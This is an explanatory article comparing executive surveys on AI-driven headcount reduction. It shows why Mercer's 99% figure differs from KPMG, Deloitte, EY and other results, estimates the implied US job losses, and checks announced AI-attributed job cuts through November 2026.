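| Nearly all the executives Mercer surveyed expected AI to lead to some headcount reduction by autumn 2027 | Yes |
| The result is a fluke of a small sample | No, 825 people are plenty |
| Nearly all executives worldwide expect the same | Only if those who took part resemble those who didn't |
| Executives expect large cuts | No, a 1% cut counts as much as a 40% cut |
| Executives expect layoffs | No, attrition would also reduce headcount |
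| 99% of companies will employ fewer people | No, Mercer counted executives' expectations |
| Executives expect their own company to shrink | Depends on whose headcount the question specified |
| Executives expect AI to remove more jobs than it adds | Depends on whether the question asked about the net effect |
| Hardly any executives were undecided | Depends on whether they could answer "don't know" |

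## Why other surveys of executives give different figures

Other surveys of business leaders have produced much lower figures than Mercer's 99%. In October 2026, 53% of American CEOs surveyed by the accounting firm KPMG were planning AI-related reductions in some areas. A year earlier, 9% of employers in another Mercer survey planned any headcount changes because of AI. In some surveys, about nine in ten CEOs expect to employ more people.

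Most of these results can be true at once because the survey questions differed. Mercer's 99% includes executives who expect a tiny reduction, possibly in one department of a growing company. Other firms asked about definite plans or about a company's total headcount. Their results make it hard to read the 99% as a forecast that nearly every company will shrink.

### Mercer's other survey that autumn

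Between 20 and 31 October 2025, at about the time Mercer was surveying executives for Global Talent Trends, 1,013 American organisations answered its survey about pay plans. In Mercer's *Most US employers plan to keep 2026 salary increases flat to 2025* (2025), only 2% of them named AI and automation as a reason for reduced hiring, and 57% reported stable hiring despite adopting AI.

The 2% is fairly easy to reconcile with the 99%. Employers in the pay survey described hiring up to October 2025, while the executives predicted the next two years. Hiring can also hold steady while layoffs reduce headcount. And only employers that had reduced hiring could give a reason for doing so. If one in five employers had reduced hiring, the 2% would be a tenth of that group.

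The respondents were different too. Mercer counted organisations in the pay survey, and the people who filled it in probably worked in HR or pay. The 99% comes from senior executives in 16 geographies. But country alone can't explain much of the gap. If the executives were split evenly, with about 52 per geography, and all those who didn't expect a reduction were American, 77% of the Americans would still have expected one.

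A third result from the pay survey is harder to reconcile with the 99%, because both figures concern AI's effect on future headcount. Only 9% of the organisations, about 91, said they planned headcount changes related to AI. The share planning cuts may be even lower, since "changes" could include increases.

The figures most likely differ because fewer people plan headcount changes than expect them. Suppose an insurer with 2,000 employees received both questionnaires. Its pay manager answers that the company plans no AI-related headcount changes, because there are none in the 2026 budget. Its chief technology officer thinks software will have replaced a few claims handlers by autumn 2027, and so expects at least some reduction. Both answers are honest. Mercer doesn't give a time frame for the 9%, but people answering a survey about 2026 pay were probably thinking about 2026.

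Stephanie Penner, who leads Mercer's career practice in the US and Canada, said AI had not yet reshaped hiring because organisations were still adapting how they operate. This is equally consistent with job cuts still to come and with executives expecting more from AI than it will deliver.

### The surveys side by side

Mercer's sister company Oliver Wyman surveys CEOs every year with the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). *The CEO Agenda 2026* (Kreacic, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The large accounting and consulting firms Deloitte, KPMG and EY run their own surveys. The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026) covers Deloitte's survey of finance chiefs, and Human Resources Director's *AI will drive growth at lower headcount, CEOs believe* (2026) covers EY's survey of CEOs.

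KPMG has published three relevant sets of results. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the newest, from October 2026, in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*. KPMG's *U.S. CEOs Sustain AI Investments and Pursue M&A* (2026) gives the results of a smaller survey published in March. KPMG (2025) lists the main findings of the oldest survey, which was conducted worldwide in the late summer of 2025. The last survey in the table is by JLL, a property services firm. In August, Tilo (2026) reported its results in *Most business leaders expect AI to grow workforces, not shrink them*.

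| Survey | Who answered | When | What the figure measures | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer, Global Talent Trends | 825 senior executives, 16 geographies | Sept–Oct 2025 | AI leads to at least some headcount reduction | 2 years | 99% |
| Mercer, pay survey | 1,013 US organisations | Oct 2025 | AI is a reason for reduced hiring | To date | 2% |
| Mercer, pay survey | Same | Same | Plans for AI-related headcount changes | Not stated | 9% |
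| KPMG, March survey | 100 US CEOs | Published March 2026 | Reductions in targeted areas, attributed to AI | 1 year | 9% |
| KPMG, October survey | 400 US CEOs | Published Oct 2026 | Planned reductions in some areas because of AI | 2–5 years | 53% |
| Deloitte | 66 UK finance chiefs | Sept–Oct 2026 | AI leads to headcount cuts | 1 year | 52% |
| EY | 1,200 CEOs, 21 countries | Aug–Sept 2026 | AI affects roles and skills more than workforce size | 3 years | About 80% |
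| Oliver Wyman and NYSE | 415 CEOs, mostly North America and Europe | Jan–March 2026 | Total headcount, any cause | 1–2 years | 45% flat, 29% cutting by over 5% |
| KPMG, worldwide survey | 1,350 CEOs, 11 markets | Aug–Sept 2025 | Growth in total headcount, any cause | 1 or 3 years | 92% |
| KPMG, October survey | 400 US CEOs | Published Oct 2026 | Growth in total headcount, any cause | 3 years | 89% |
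| JLL | Over 2,200 executives and property managers, 21 countries | Jan–April 2026 | Net change in headcount | 3–5 years | 61% growth, 39% reduction |

### Some areas or the whole company

KPMG's October survey shows most clearly how a company can cut some jobs while growing overall. Of the 400 CEOs, 53% were planning reductions in some areas because of AI, and 89% expected their total headcount to rise over the next three years. Since these shares add up to 142%, at least 42% of the CEOs must be in both groups.

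If a retailer loses call-centre jobs to AI but adds a larger number in its warehouses, its head would belong in both of KPMG's groups and perhaps in Mercer's 99%.

The 89% of CEOs who expected to add workers needs as much caution as the 99%, because it too includes very small changes. In KPMG's results, 60% of the CEOs expected headcount to grow by less than 5% over three years, 26% expected 6% to 10%, and 2% expected 11% to 25%. Taking the middle of each band and counting everyone else as zero gives average growth of about 4% over the period, or a little over 1% a year.

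When Lichtenberg asked how CEOs could be planning more cuts, more retraining and more hiring all at once, KPMG's US chief executive, Tim Walsh, replied, "You've got to discount the percentages." Walsh agreed with the direction of the results, and his advice is sensible for Mercer's survey too.

KPMG's worldwide survey is even more useful here because it took place at nearly the same time as Mercer's. The fieldwork ran from 5 August to 10 September 2025, according to Dataconomy (2025), and covered companies with yearly revenue of more than $500 million. KPMG found that 92% of CEOs planned to increase headcount. One page of its findings gives the period as the next 12 months, but KPMG (2025), which introduces the same survey, refers to a larger workforce over three years.

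If Mercer's executives had held the same views as KPMG's CEOs, at least 91% of them would have expected AI to reduce headcount while their own workforces grew. The two groups surely differed somewhat, since Mercer's included finance and technology chiefs, and some may have worked for smaller companies. But the groups would have to differ enormously for nearly all of one to expect smaller workforces and nearly all of the other to expect larger ones. It is much more likely that many of Mercer's executives were thinking of the jobs AI would remove, without offsetting them against the jobs their companies would add.

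That still doesn't explain the whole gap. In the same 2025 survey, KPMG also asked about AI-related reductions in some areas, which a company could make even while growing overall. Only 35% of the CEOs were planning any over the next two to five years, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). KPMG's question seems nearly as easy to say yes to as Mercer's, and it covered a longer period.

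Question format may explain much of the remaining difference. In KPMG's October 2026 results, the shares of CEOs planning reductions (53%), redesigning jobs (86%), retraining people (83%) and hiring for AI skills (79%) add up to 301%, so CEOs evidently chose several items from a list. A CEO who expects a very small reduction can easily leave that item blank. Mercer may have asked executives to choose from ranges of headcount change, in which case the same CEO would have had to pick a small reduction.

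### How big a change has to be

In its survey, Oliver Wyman asked CEOs how they expected their organisation's "approach to workforce size to evolve" over the next one to two years. The question didn't mention AI. In response, 45% expected to keep headcount flat and 29% expected to cut it by more than 5%. The remaining 26% were presumably planning to grow.

Since the cuts start at 5%, a CEO who expected to lose 3% of the workforce, or 30 jobs in a company of 1,000, probably counted as "flat". Mercer would have recorded the same loss as a headcount reduction. So the 29% and the 99% could both be accurate if most companies lose a few jobs to AI and only a minority make substantial cuts.

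Kreacic and colleagues also report that 74% of CEOs were freezing or reducing headcount, up from 67% in 2025. The increase came entirely from freezes. In 2025, 31% were keeping headcount flat, which leaves 36% making cuts. The share making cuts then fell to 29%, while the share keeping headcount flat rose to 45%. The share increasing headcount also fell, from 33% to 26%.

A change in who answered is unlikely to have caused the fall in the share of CEOs making cuts. At least 140 of the 165 CEOs in the 2025 survey were North American, compared with 231 of 415 in 2026, when many more Europeans took part. European CEOs were more likely to be making cuts (38%, against 23% in North America), so including more of them should have raised the share.

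In JLL's survey, 61% expected growth and 39% expected a reduction. These add up to 100%, so JLL apparently either didn't offer "about the same" as an answer or left those responses out. This helps explain why larger shares expected growth and reduction than in Oliver Wyman's survey. JLL's respondents were also looking further ahead, three to five years, which is long enough for most companies to change size.

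Figures also differ when a survey offers a middle option and asks about a single year. Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* reports that in January 2026, 53% of companies planned to increase headcount over the rest of the year, 29% planned no change and 18% planned a reduction. The 18% includes cuts of any size and for any reason.

### Because of AI, or for any reason

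In JLL's survey, 61% of business leaders expected net growth in headcount. Tilo's headline attributes that expected growth to AI, but it could also come from new customers, acquisitions or a stronger economy. The closest figure about AI itself is the 60% who believed it would reinvent human roles instead of replacing them, and someone could believe that and still expect AI to leave a company with fewer people. The survey is good evidence that most of these leaders expected to employ more people even with AI, but weaker evidence that they expected AI to be the reason.

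Readers could make a similar mistake with KPMG's October results. In International Business Times' *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (2026), as in Lichtenberg's article, the planned reductions are a response to AI, while the 89% figure refers to total headcount, whatever the reason for the change. Subtracting one from the other would not give AI's net effect on employment, which is the jobs it adds minus the jobs it removes.

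The March survey comes closer to separating the causes. More than one in five of the 100 CEOs expected reductions in targeted areas over the next year, and 9% of the CEOs attributed reductions to AI, so counting every cause more than doubles the figure. Another 55% expected AI to increase their hiring, and 36% expected "no net workforce change" (KPMG, 2026).

The 55%, 36% and 9% add up to 100%, so they may be the three answers to one question about AI's overall effect. If so, the 9% would be the CEOs who expected AI to shrink their workforce on balance. Some of the 55% could also have expected AI to remove jobs, but with more hiring elsewhere to make up for it, and Mercer might have counted them among its 99%.

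### How far ahead people are looking

More executives should expect job cuts over a longer period, because companies have more time to make them. KPMG's results fit this. In its 2025 survey, 35% of CEOs planned AI-related reductions over two to five years, while in its March 2026 survey only 9% expected them within one year. Both questions concerned particular areas of a company, but the first survey was worldwide and the second American, which may explain part of the difference.

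The time horizon can't explain why Mercer's figure of 99% is so much higher than KPMG's 53%. KPMG's CEOs were considering the next five years, compared with two in Mercer's survey, and all else being equal, more people should expect a reduction over the longer period. Other differences between the surveys must therefore be large enough to offset the effect of the horizon and still produce the gap.

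In Deloitte's survey, conducted between 17 September and 1 October 2026, 34 of 66 British finance chiefs (52%) expected AI to lead to headcount cuts over the next year, a high share for such a short period. Random sampling error alone gives a range of about 40% to 63%, by the Wilson formula. The Straits Times headline about "more than half of British firms" therefore overstates the result, because the true share could be below half and the respondents work for large companies. At least 37 of the 66 worked for companies in the FTSE 100 or FTSE 250, the stock indices of Britain's biggest listed companies.

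Chance can't explain the gap between Deloitte's 52% and the 9% in KPMG's March survey, which also had a one-year horizon. With 100 respondents, the range for KPMG's figure is about 5% to 16%, far below Deloitte's range. Deloitte's survey took place at least six months later, in a country where, according to The Straits Times, high employment costs were already encouraging firms to expand with fewer staff. Deloitte also surveyed finance chiefs rather than CEOs. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, but the two surveys don't show which contributed most.

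Deloitte's result is the closest of these to Mercer's, because both concern AI and headcount and both periods end around autumn 2027. A year after Mercer's fieldwork, about half of Deloitte's small group of finance chiefs expected AI-related cuts in the remaining year of Mercer's period. The other half may have expected none, or may already have made their cuts. Probably only a few had already made them, because 67% of the finance chiefs said they had achieved just a quarter of the changes they ultimately expected from AI.

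### Who answers, and about whose workforce

The mix of respondents can change a result by 15 or 20 percentage points, judging by the differences within the Oliver Wyman survey. In that survey, 39% of CEOs at companies with more than $10 billion in revenue planned reductions, compared with 28% at smaller companies. The share was 43% in technology, media and telecoms. CEOs with the longest planning horizons were the most likely of all to plan cuts. A survey with many large technology companies will therefore show a higher share of executives planning cuts than one with many small manufacturers, even if the executives answer the same question.

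A respondent's job may also affect the answer. Finance chiefs manage costs and may think of AI first as a way to save money. CEOs often have to persuade investors that their companies will grow. JLL's sample included managers of corporate property, who need to know how many people a building will hold but don't usually decide how many the company employs. These are guesses. Measuring the effect would require asking the same question of several kinds of executive at the same companies.

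The figures also depend on whose workforce the executives have in mind. In EY's survey, 46% of the Canadian CEOs at large companies believed that "many companies" would reach their long-term growth targets with a smaller workforce. The article in Human Resources Director opens by saying that these CEOs expect this of "their organizations". That is a different claim, because a CEO could expect many companies to shrink their workforce without expecting their own to.

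Without the wording of Mercer's question, we also can't tell whether the 99% of executives expect AI to reduce headcount at their own companies or among employers in general. The first would be a remarkable forecast, but the second would be almost a truism.

### Junior roles: cuts or hiring priorities

In the Oliver Wyman survey, the share of CEOs planning to shift away from junior roles rose from 17% in 2025 to 43% in 2026, and 33% were shifting towards mid-level roles. Tom's Hardware used this survey to support the claim about young workers that it attributed to Mercer.

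The published accounts describe these CEOs' plans differently. Kreacic and colleagues write in places that companies are "reducing junior roles". Oliver Wyman's press release, *CEOs Convert Disruption Into Competitive Advantage* (2026), says CEOs plan to "deprioritize hiring for junior roles" within a year. The CEOs were instead answering a question about how they expected the "seniority mix" of their workforce to change over one to two years.

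A company can reduce its share of junior staff without cutting any junior jobs. Suppose 300 of a firm's 1,000 employees are junior. If it hires 100 mid-level people and keeps everyone else, the junior share falls from 30% to 27%. A firm that dismissed 40 of its 300 juniors and hired nobody would end up with almost the same mix, and both CEOs could say they were shifting away from junior roles. The 43% figure therefore shows that many companies want a smaller proportion of junior staff, but not how many plan to cut junior jobs.

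The rise from 17% to 43% in the share of CEOs turning away from junior roles probably exaggerates the change as well, partly because the 2026 sample included more Europeans. That year, 50% of European CEOs were turning away from junior roles, as were 69% of those in Asia-Pacific, although only 36 CEOs from that region took part. In North America, where the samples are easier to compare, the share rose by 13 points, half the 26-point rise in the survey as a whole. Kreacic and colleagues found that the worldwide trends held in a matched group of NYSE-listed companies, so the direction of the change is fairly secure.

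AI's part in this is also less certain than it sounds. Kreacic and colleagues describe AI as a force that is changing the shape of the workforce, but when they asked about seniority, they didn't ask for a cause. The press release also says that 24% of the companies leading in AI plan to hire more junior staff. In the report, that is the share of "AI ROI leaders" (companies with cost savings or revenue gains of more than 10% from AI) that are shifting towards junior workers, or about 12 CEOs. The press release leaves out that 50% of the same group are shifting away from junior workers.

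### Fair and unfair comparisons

The safest comparison is between two rounds of the same survey that ask the same question. In KPMG's survey, the share of CEOs planning AI-related reductions in some areas rose from 35% in 2025 to 53% in 2026. However, Lichtenberg gives the 35% as the earlier result of the American survey, while Axios gives it as the share of CEOs worldwide. Both could be right if American and other CEOs answered alike in 2025. If they didn't, part of the rise could reflect a difference between countries.

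With that reservation, the rise is the best evidence in these surveys that executives came to expect more AI-related cuts after Mercer's fieldwork. Mercer's measure could hardly have shown the change, because a figure of 99% can rise by only one point, even if the cuts executives expect double in size.

Surveys by different firms can also support each other when their questions are similar. Mercer's pay survey and KPMG's March survey were both American, and both probably concerned the following year or so. The figure was 9% for AI-related headcount changes in one and for AI-related reductions in the other. The questions were not identical and KPMG's sample was small, but probably only about one in ten American employers were planning immediate AI-related job cuts in the winter of 2025–26.

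EY reports that four in five CEOs expect AI to affect roles, skills and the organisation of work more than the size of the workforce. This figure doesn't conflict with Mercer's 99%, and the two are best not compared, because EY asked which effect would be greater. A CEO who expected to cut a tenth of the workforce and redesign every remaining job would count towards both figures.

The 69% figure in LHH's *Nearly 7 in 10 U.S. Leaders Anticipate Layoffs in the Next Year* (2026) covers layoffs for any reason, so it is not a forecast about AI. The survey seems closer to the headlines about Mercer because it does concern layoffs.

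The World Economic Forum's *Chief People Officers’ Outlook* (2026) is the least comparable, so the table omits it. Between January and March 2026, the Forum asked heads of HR at large employers about net job creation in their industry over the coming year. Of those surveyed, 35% expected it to be stronger and 43% expected it to be weaker. They were describing their industries, not their own companies, and AI was only one of many things that could have influenced their answers. An industry with weaker job creation may also still be adding jobs, but more slowly.

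## From a share of companies to a number of jobs

Turning Mercer's 99% into a number of jobs requires knowing how deeply each company would cut and how many people it employs. At the end of 2025, two research teams asked executives about the size of the change. Their results imply that after two years AI would leave the United States with about a million fewer jobs than it would otherwise have, a little under 1% of the total. Under other reasonable assumptions, the loss could be half that or nearly three times as much.

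### The same headline, twenty times the jobs

Suppose 1,000 firms employ 1,000 workers each, and AI leads 990 of the firms to cut staff. The headline figure is 99% whether each of the 990 cuts 5 jobs (0.5%) or 100 (10%), but the total loss is 4,950 of the million jobs in the first case and 99,000 in the second.

For firms of equal size, the calculation is:

$$\text{jobs lost} = \text{share of firms cutting} \times \text{average cut} \times \text{total employment}$$

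The average cut covers only the firms that cut jobs, so the number of jobs lost is the share of firms that cut, times their average cut, times total employment at all firms. In the milder case, that is 0.99 × 0.005 × 1,000,000 = 4,950 jobs.

A small share of firms can also cut more jobs than a large share. If only 100 of the 1,000 firms made cuts, but each cut 10% of its jobs, they would eliminate 10,000 jobs. That is about twice as many as if 990 firms each cut 0.5%, yet the headline figure would be 10% instead of 99%.

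Mercer's 99% is only a rough proxy for the share of firms that expect AI to reduce headcount, because Mercer counted executives. It also doesn't show how large the reductions would be, and neither does the figure in The Straits Times that 52% of British finance chiefs expected AI to cut headcount.

### Weighting by firm size

Real firms differ enormously in size. Suppose that 990 firms employ 100 people each and 10 firms employ 10,000 each, so that each group has about 100,000 workers:

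| Which firms cut 5% of their staff | Share of firms cutting | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| The 990 small firms | 99% | 4,950 |
| The 10 large firms | 1% | 5,000 |

Researchers avoid this problem by weighting each answer by the number of people the firm employs. If a retailer with 10,000 staff expects a 2% cut and a bakery with 10 staff expects none, the simple average is 1%, but the two firms together would lose almost 2% of their jobs. Nobody outside Mercer can weight the 99% this way, because Marsh doesn't break down the executives by company size.

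### What American finance chiefs expected

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) provides the data needed for the calculation. The researchers, from Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, surveyed 734 executives, mostly chief financial officers (CFOs), between November 2025 and January 2026. Most belonged to the CFO Survey, a panel surveyed every quarter. The median firm had 118 employees, and about 22% of the firms had at least 500.

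According to the *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (2026), the team asked CFOs how they expected their own firm's use of AI to affect its total employment over the next 12 months. They could choose an increase or decrease of 1–5%, 5.1–10% or more than 10%, choose "little to no change", or say they were unsure. As in Oliver Wyman's survey, someone who expected a very small cut, such as 0.5%, would probably have counted as expecting no change.

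The team calculated averages using the midpoint of each band, and 15% for changes of more than 10%. Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.70% in 2026, while smaller firms expected a gain of 0.08%. The simple average across all firms was an expected fall of about 0.1%.

Baslandze and colleagues then adjusted the sample to match the actual mix of firm sizes and industries, and weighted each firm by its employment. They estimated a loss of 501,836 jobs in 2026, just under 0.4% of the workforce. The weighted fall is about four times the simple average, mainly because the firms that expect cuts employ so many people.

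That total is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 262,000 to 741,000 jobs. About three-quarters of the expected loss is in finance and in high-skill services, which include healthcare, education and professional services. The expected losses in manufacturing and construction, and in low-skill services such as shops and restaurants, are too small to distinguish from zero.

The link with size is strongest among firms that invest in AI. In that group, firms with ten times as many employees expected, on average, an effect on employment about 0.7 percentage points lower. In an interview for the Richmond Fed's *What CFOs Say About AI Adoption* (2026), Sonya Waddell, one of the researchers, suggested two reasons. People in large firms tend to do a narrower set of tasks, which makes their jobs easier to automate, and a large wage bill gives a firm more reason to automate them.

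### Where "nine times" comes from

Angelo (2026) brought the survey to a wider public in the Fortune article *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*. Angelo compared the expected loss of 502,000 jobs with the approximately 55,000 layoffs that American employers had attributed to AI in 2025, but also described the loss, 0.4% of about 125 million jobs, as a rounding error. John Graham, one of the researchers, told the magazine that this was not "the doomsday job scenario" of some headlines.

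The ninefold increase comes from comparing different measures: 55,000 layoffs that employers announced and blamed on AI, and an expected fall of 502,000 in total employment. The second figure includes vacancies that firms leave unfilled and subtracts the jobs that other firms add.

The CFOs reported that AI had almost no effect on employment in 2025, at both large and small firms, and this is a fairer baseline. They were therefore predicting that a measurable effect would begin in 2026, and their answers don't show that layoffs would multiply by nine.

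Angelo also reports that 44% of the CFOs planned AI-related job cuts, and a photo caption refers to these as layoffs. The 44% comes from an open question about roles that AI had replaced or that CFOs expected it to replace. Half wrote that there were none, and 6% were unsure. A CFO who named a role may have meant one that AI had already replaced, or one whose former holder now does other work.

Even the firms that named such roles expected AI to reduce their employment by an average of only 0.55% in 2026, or five or six jobs in a firm of 1,000. The firms that named none expected a gain of 0.22%.

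### Executives in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It used existing business panels run by the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Sydney. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and don't pay them, so impostors have little reason or opportunity to join.

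The executives estimated how AI had changed the number of employees in their own business over the past three years and how it would change that number over the next three. They answered the same questions about productivity, which the researchers defined as sales per employee.

| Average effect of AI | Employment, past 3 years | Employment, next 3 years | Productivity, past 3 years | Productivity, next 3 years |
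|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.09% | −1.19% | +0.24% | +2.25% |
| United Kingdom | −0.14% | −1.36% | +0.29% | +1.86% |
| Germany | +0.07% | −0.06% | +0.24% | +0.87% |
| Australia | +0.32% | +0.05% | +0.49% | +0.92% |
| All four | 0.00% | −0.68% | +0.29% | +1.44% |

More than 90% reported no effect on employment so far. 63% expected no future effect, 18% expected a fall of less than 5% and 8% expected a larger fall. The remaining 11% or so expected AI to increase their workforce.

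In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, only 26% expected AI to shrink their own workforce within three years, while 99% of Mercer's executives expected some reduction within two. The surveys were only weeks apart. Mercer's executives may have worked for larger companies, but Yotzov and colleagues gave large employers more weight in three of their four countries. The gap is another sign that many of Mercer's executives expected very small reductions or were not thinking of their own company's total.

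Expectations were already changing, though. Early in 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years, and by the following winter they expected a 1.4% reduction. American employees, unlike their bosses, expected AI to increase employment at their firms, by about 0.5%.

Yotzov and colleagues estimate that the four countries would have about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. They seem to have multiplied the average reduction of 0.68% by all the workers in the four countries, about 255 million people. Their results probably imply a larger number, because that average weights each country by its number of responses rather than its number of workers. Germany supplied about 2,500 responses and the United States roughly 1,000.

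But about 160 million of those workers are American, and American executives expected a much larger fall than German ones. Germany has about 46 million workers, the United Kingdom 34 million and Australia 15 million. Applying each country's percentage to its own workers gives a loss of about 2.4 million jobs, over a third more than the published estimate.

The two surveys agree closely for the United States. A fall of 1.19% over three years is about 0.4% a year, almost exactly what the CFOs expected for 2026. The agreement is a little less impressive than it seems, because the Atlanta Fed worked on both surveys and both asked executives to choose from bands. The CFOs expected most of the losses in finance and high-skill services, while in the other survey, executives in British retail and hospitality expected the deepest cuts.

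### Jobs removed and jobs added

AI's *gross* effect on employment is the number of jobs it removes, while its net effect also includes the jobs it adds. If an insurer uses AI to replace 60 claims handlers and hires 45 people to run and check the new systems, the gross loss is 60 jobs and the net loss is 15. An executive asked about total employment should give the net loss of 15, even if none of the 60 claims handlers gets one of the new jobs.

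On average, the CFOs expected the share of their staff in routine clerical work to fall by about 2.2 percentage points between 2025 and 2028, and the share in skilled technical work to rise by about 1.4 points. A firm that stayed at 1,000 people would lose about 22 clerical jobs and gain about 14 technical jobs and 8 of other kinds, for no net loss. These changes may not all be due to AI, because the CFOs were asked only how their workforce would be divided.

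An average can also understate job losses, because gains at some firms offset losses at others. In the four-country survey, the firms that expected AI to shrink their workforce would by themselves reduce total employment by about 1.05%. Including the firms that expected to grow because of AI lowers the average reduction to 0.68%.

Neither survey captures AI's net effect on the whole economy. Yotzov and colleagues note that their panels exclude companies that don't exist yet, and that they didn't ask executives to predict how higher profits, higher wages or lower prices would affect employment. New companies and these wider effects could create jobs elsewhere. But few executives would predict that a rival with better AI will put them out of business, so the surveys probably miss some losses too. *Generative AI* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, concludes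 that the long-run result depends on the balance between the jobs AI displaces and the work it creates, and that the two may happen at different speeds.

Total employment can grow even if AI causes a net loss of jobs. The Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026) reports a later round of the CFO Survey, in which finance chiefs expected full-time employment at their firms to grow by an average of 3.6% in 2026. If AI lowers growth by 0.4 percentage points, employment would have grown by 4.0% without it. The 502,000 "lost" jobs are mostly jobs that firms would otherwise have added or refilled.

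### How much attrition can absorb

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and 100 of them resign or retire each year, a turnover rate of 10%. If it replaces only 50 of them, it shrinks by 5% without laying anyone off. The share of departing employees it doesn't replace equals the size of the cut divided by the turnover rate, here 5% ÷ 10%, or half.

| Cut in one year | Leavers not replaced | People hired | People laid off |
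|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 of 100 | 96 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 of 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 100 of 100 | 0 | 50 |

American executives expected AI to cut headcount by roughly 0.4% each year. A cut that size would be barely noticeable in this firm, which would hire 96 people instead of 100.

Attrition covers fewer of the cuts when they all fall on one department. If AI made 50 of the 60 jobs in a call centre unnecessary, the firm could expect only about 6 people to leave in an ordinary year. It would have to find other work for the remaining 44 or lay them off. Attrition also slows when jobs are scarce, because fewer people risk resigning.

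Still, executives seem to expect most of the reduction to come from reduced hiring. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected AI to shrink their workforce how this would happen. The firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more existing employees leaving. American firms could do the same. In the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026), most firms were still hiring in early 2026, but more to replace leavers than to fill new positions, and very few expected layoffs.

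If the British split applied to the 502,000 American jobs, about 335,000 would be hires that never happened and about 167,000 would be extra departures, some of which might be voluntary. The extra departures would be about three times the 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025, while the full 502,000 is about nine times that number.

### The range of estimates

The table below applies the two surveys to the 125 million American jobs in Angelo's article, over two years to match Mercer's question.

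| Estimate | What it assumes | Share of jobs | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The bottom of the CFO survey's confidence interval is right for 2026, and 2027 is the same | 0.4% | 0.5 million |
| Middle, from the CFO survey | The central estimate is right for 2026, and 2027 is the same | 0.8% | 1.0 million |
| Middle, from the four-country survey | The American fall of 1.19% is spread evenly over three years | 0.8% | 1.0 million |
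| High | Large cuts are deeper than the researchers assumed, and the whole three-year fall comes within two years | 2.2% | 2.7 million |

The high estimate allows for larger cuts than Yotzov and colleagues assumed. They counted every expected fall of more than 5% as 7.5%, but some companies cut far more. Angelo reports that the payments company Block cut about 40% of its workforce because of AI. If the 8% of firms that expected a fall of more than 5% expected an average of 20%, the overall fall would be one percentage point larger. Adding that point to the American figure of 1.19% gives 2.2%.

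All four estimates are for net losses at existing firms, so the number of jobs removed would be higher. The lowest also assumes that AI's effect won't grow in 2027, which seems unlikely given how quickly British executives revised their expectations during 2025. And Graham told Fortune that the CFO survey doesn't rule out larger losses in two, three or five years. The true expectation is therefore probably in the upper half of the range.

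Mercer's 99% alone is consistent with a far wider range of job losses. Applied to the same 125 million jobs, it could mean a loss of about 600,000 if every firm that made cuts lost 0.5% of its staff, or over 12 million if each lost 10%. When researchers asked executives about the size of the change, their answers were much closer to the lower figure.

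## Checking the expectation against layoffs and employment since 2025

From October 2025 to November 2026, employers in the United States blamed AI for about 180,000 announced job cuts. Roughly as many Americans filed new unemployment claims in a single week in late 2026, when claims were at their lowest since 1969. Employment has weakened among young people in jobs exposed to AI, and call centres employ fewer people than they did in 2023, but total American employment shows no large fall. Mercer's executives could still be right, since they expected only "at least some" reduction by autumn 2027, and counts of job cuts seldom include posts that companies leave unfilled.

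### What counts as an AI job cut

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announced and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

Challenger counts announced job cuts, which aren't quite the same as layoffs. Some of the posts may already be empty, and some of the cuts may never happen. The count also includes people who accept buyouts, 9,819 of them in the first seven months of 2026. If a plan runs over several years, the whole announced figure goes into the count at once. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, advises caution because the count doesn't separate cuts due soon from cuts planned for much later.

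Whether Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) attributes a job cut to AI depends largely on how the employer explains it. Visa said it would cut 7% of its jobs to become more efficient, with AI changing how its people work, so Challenger attributed the cuts to AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing posts after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. Because the hospital hadn't made clear what the software was, Challenger listed the 12 posts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

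The count therefore includes all of Visa's cuts, even though the company was describing how AI would change work in the future. New software may already have taken over some of the nurses' work, but the count excludes their posts.

### The monthly figures

Mercer's executives answered in September and October 2025. The table starts in October, and "about" marks figures worked out from rounded shares.

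| Month | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 153,074 | 31,039 | 20% |
| November–December 2025 | 106,874 | 6,422 | 6% |
| January 2026 | 108,435 | about 8,000 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 5,000 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | about 15,000 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
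| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August–September | 96,162 | about 7,400 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

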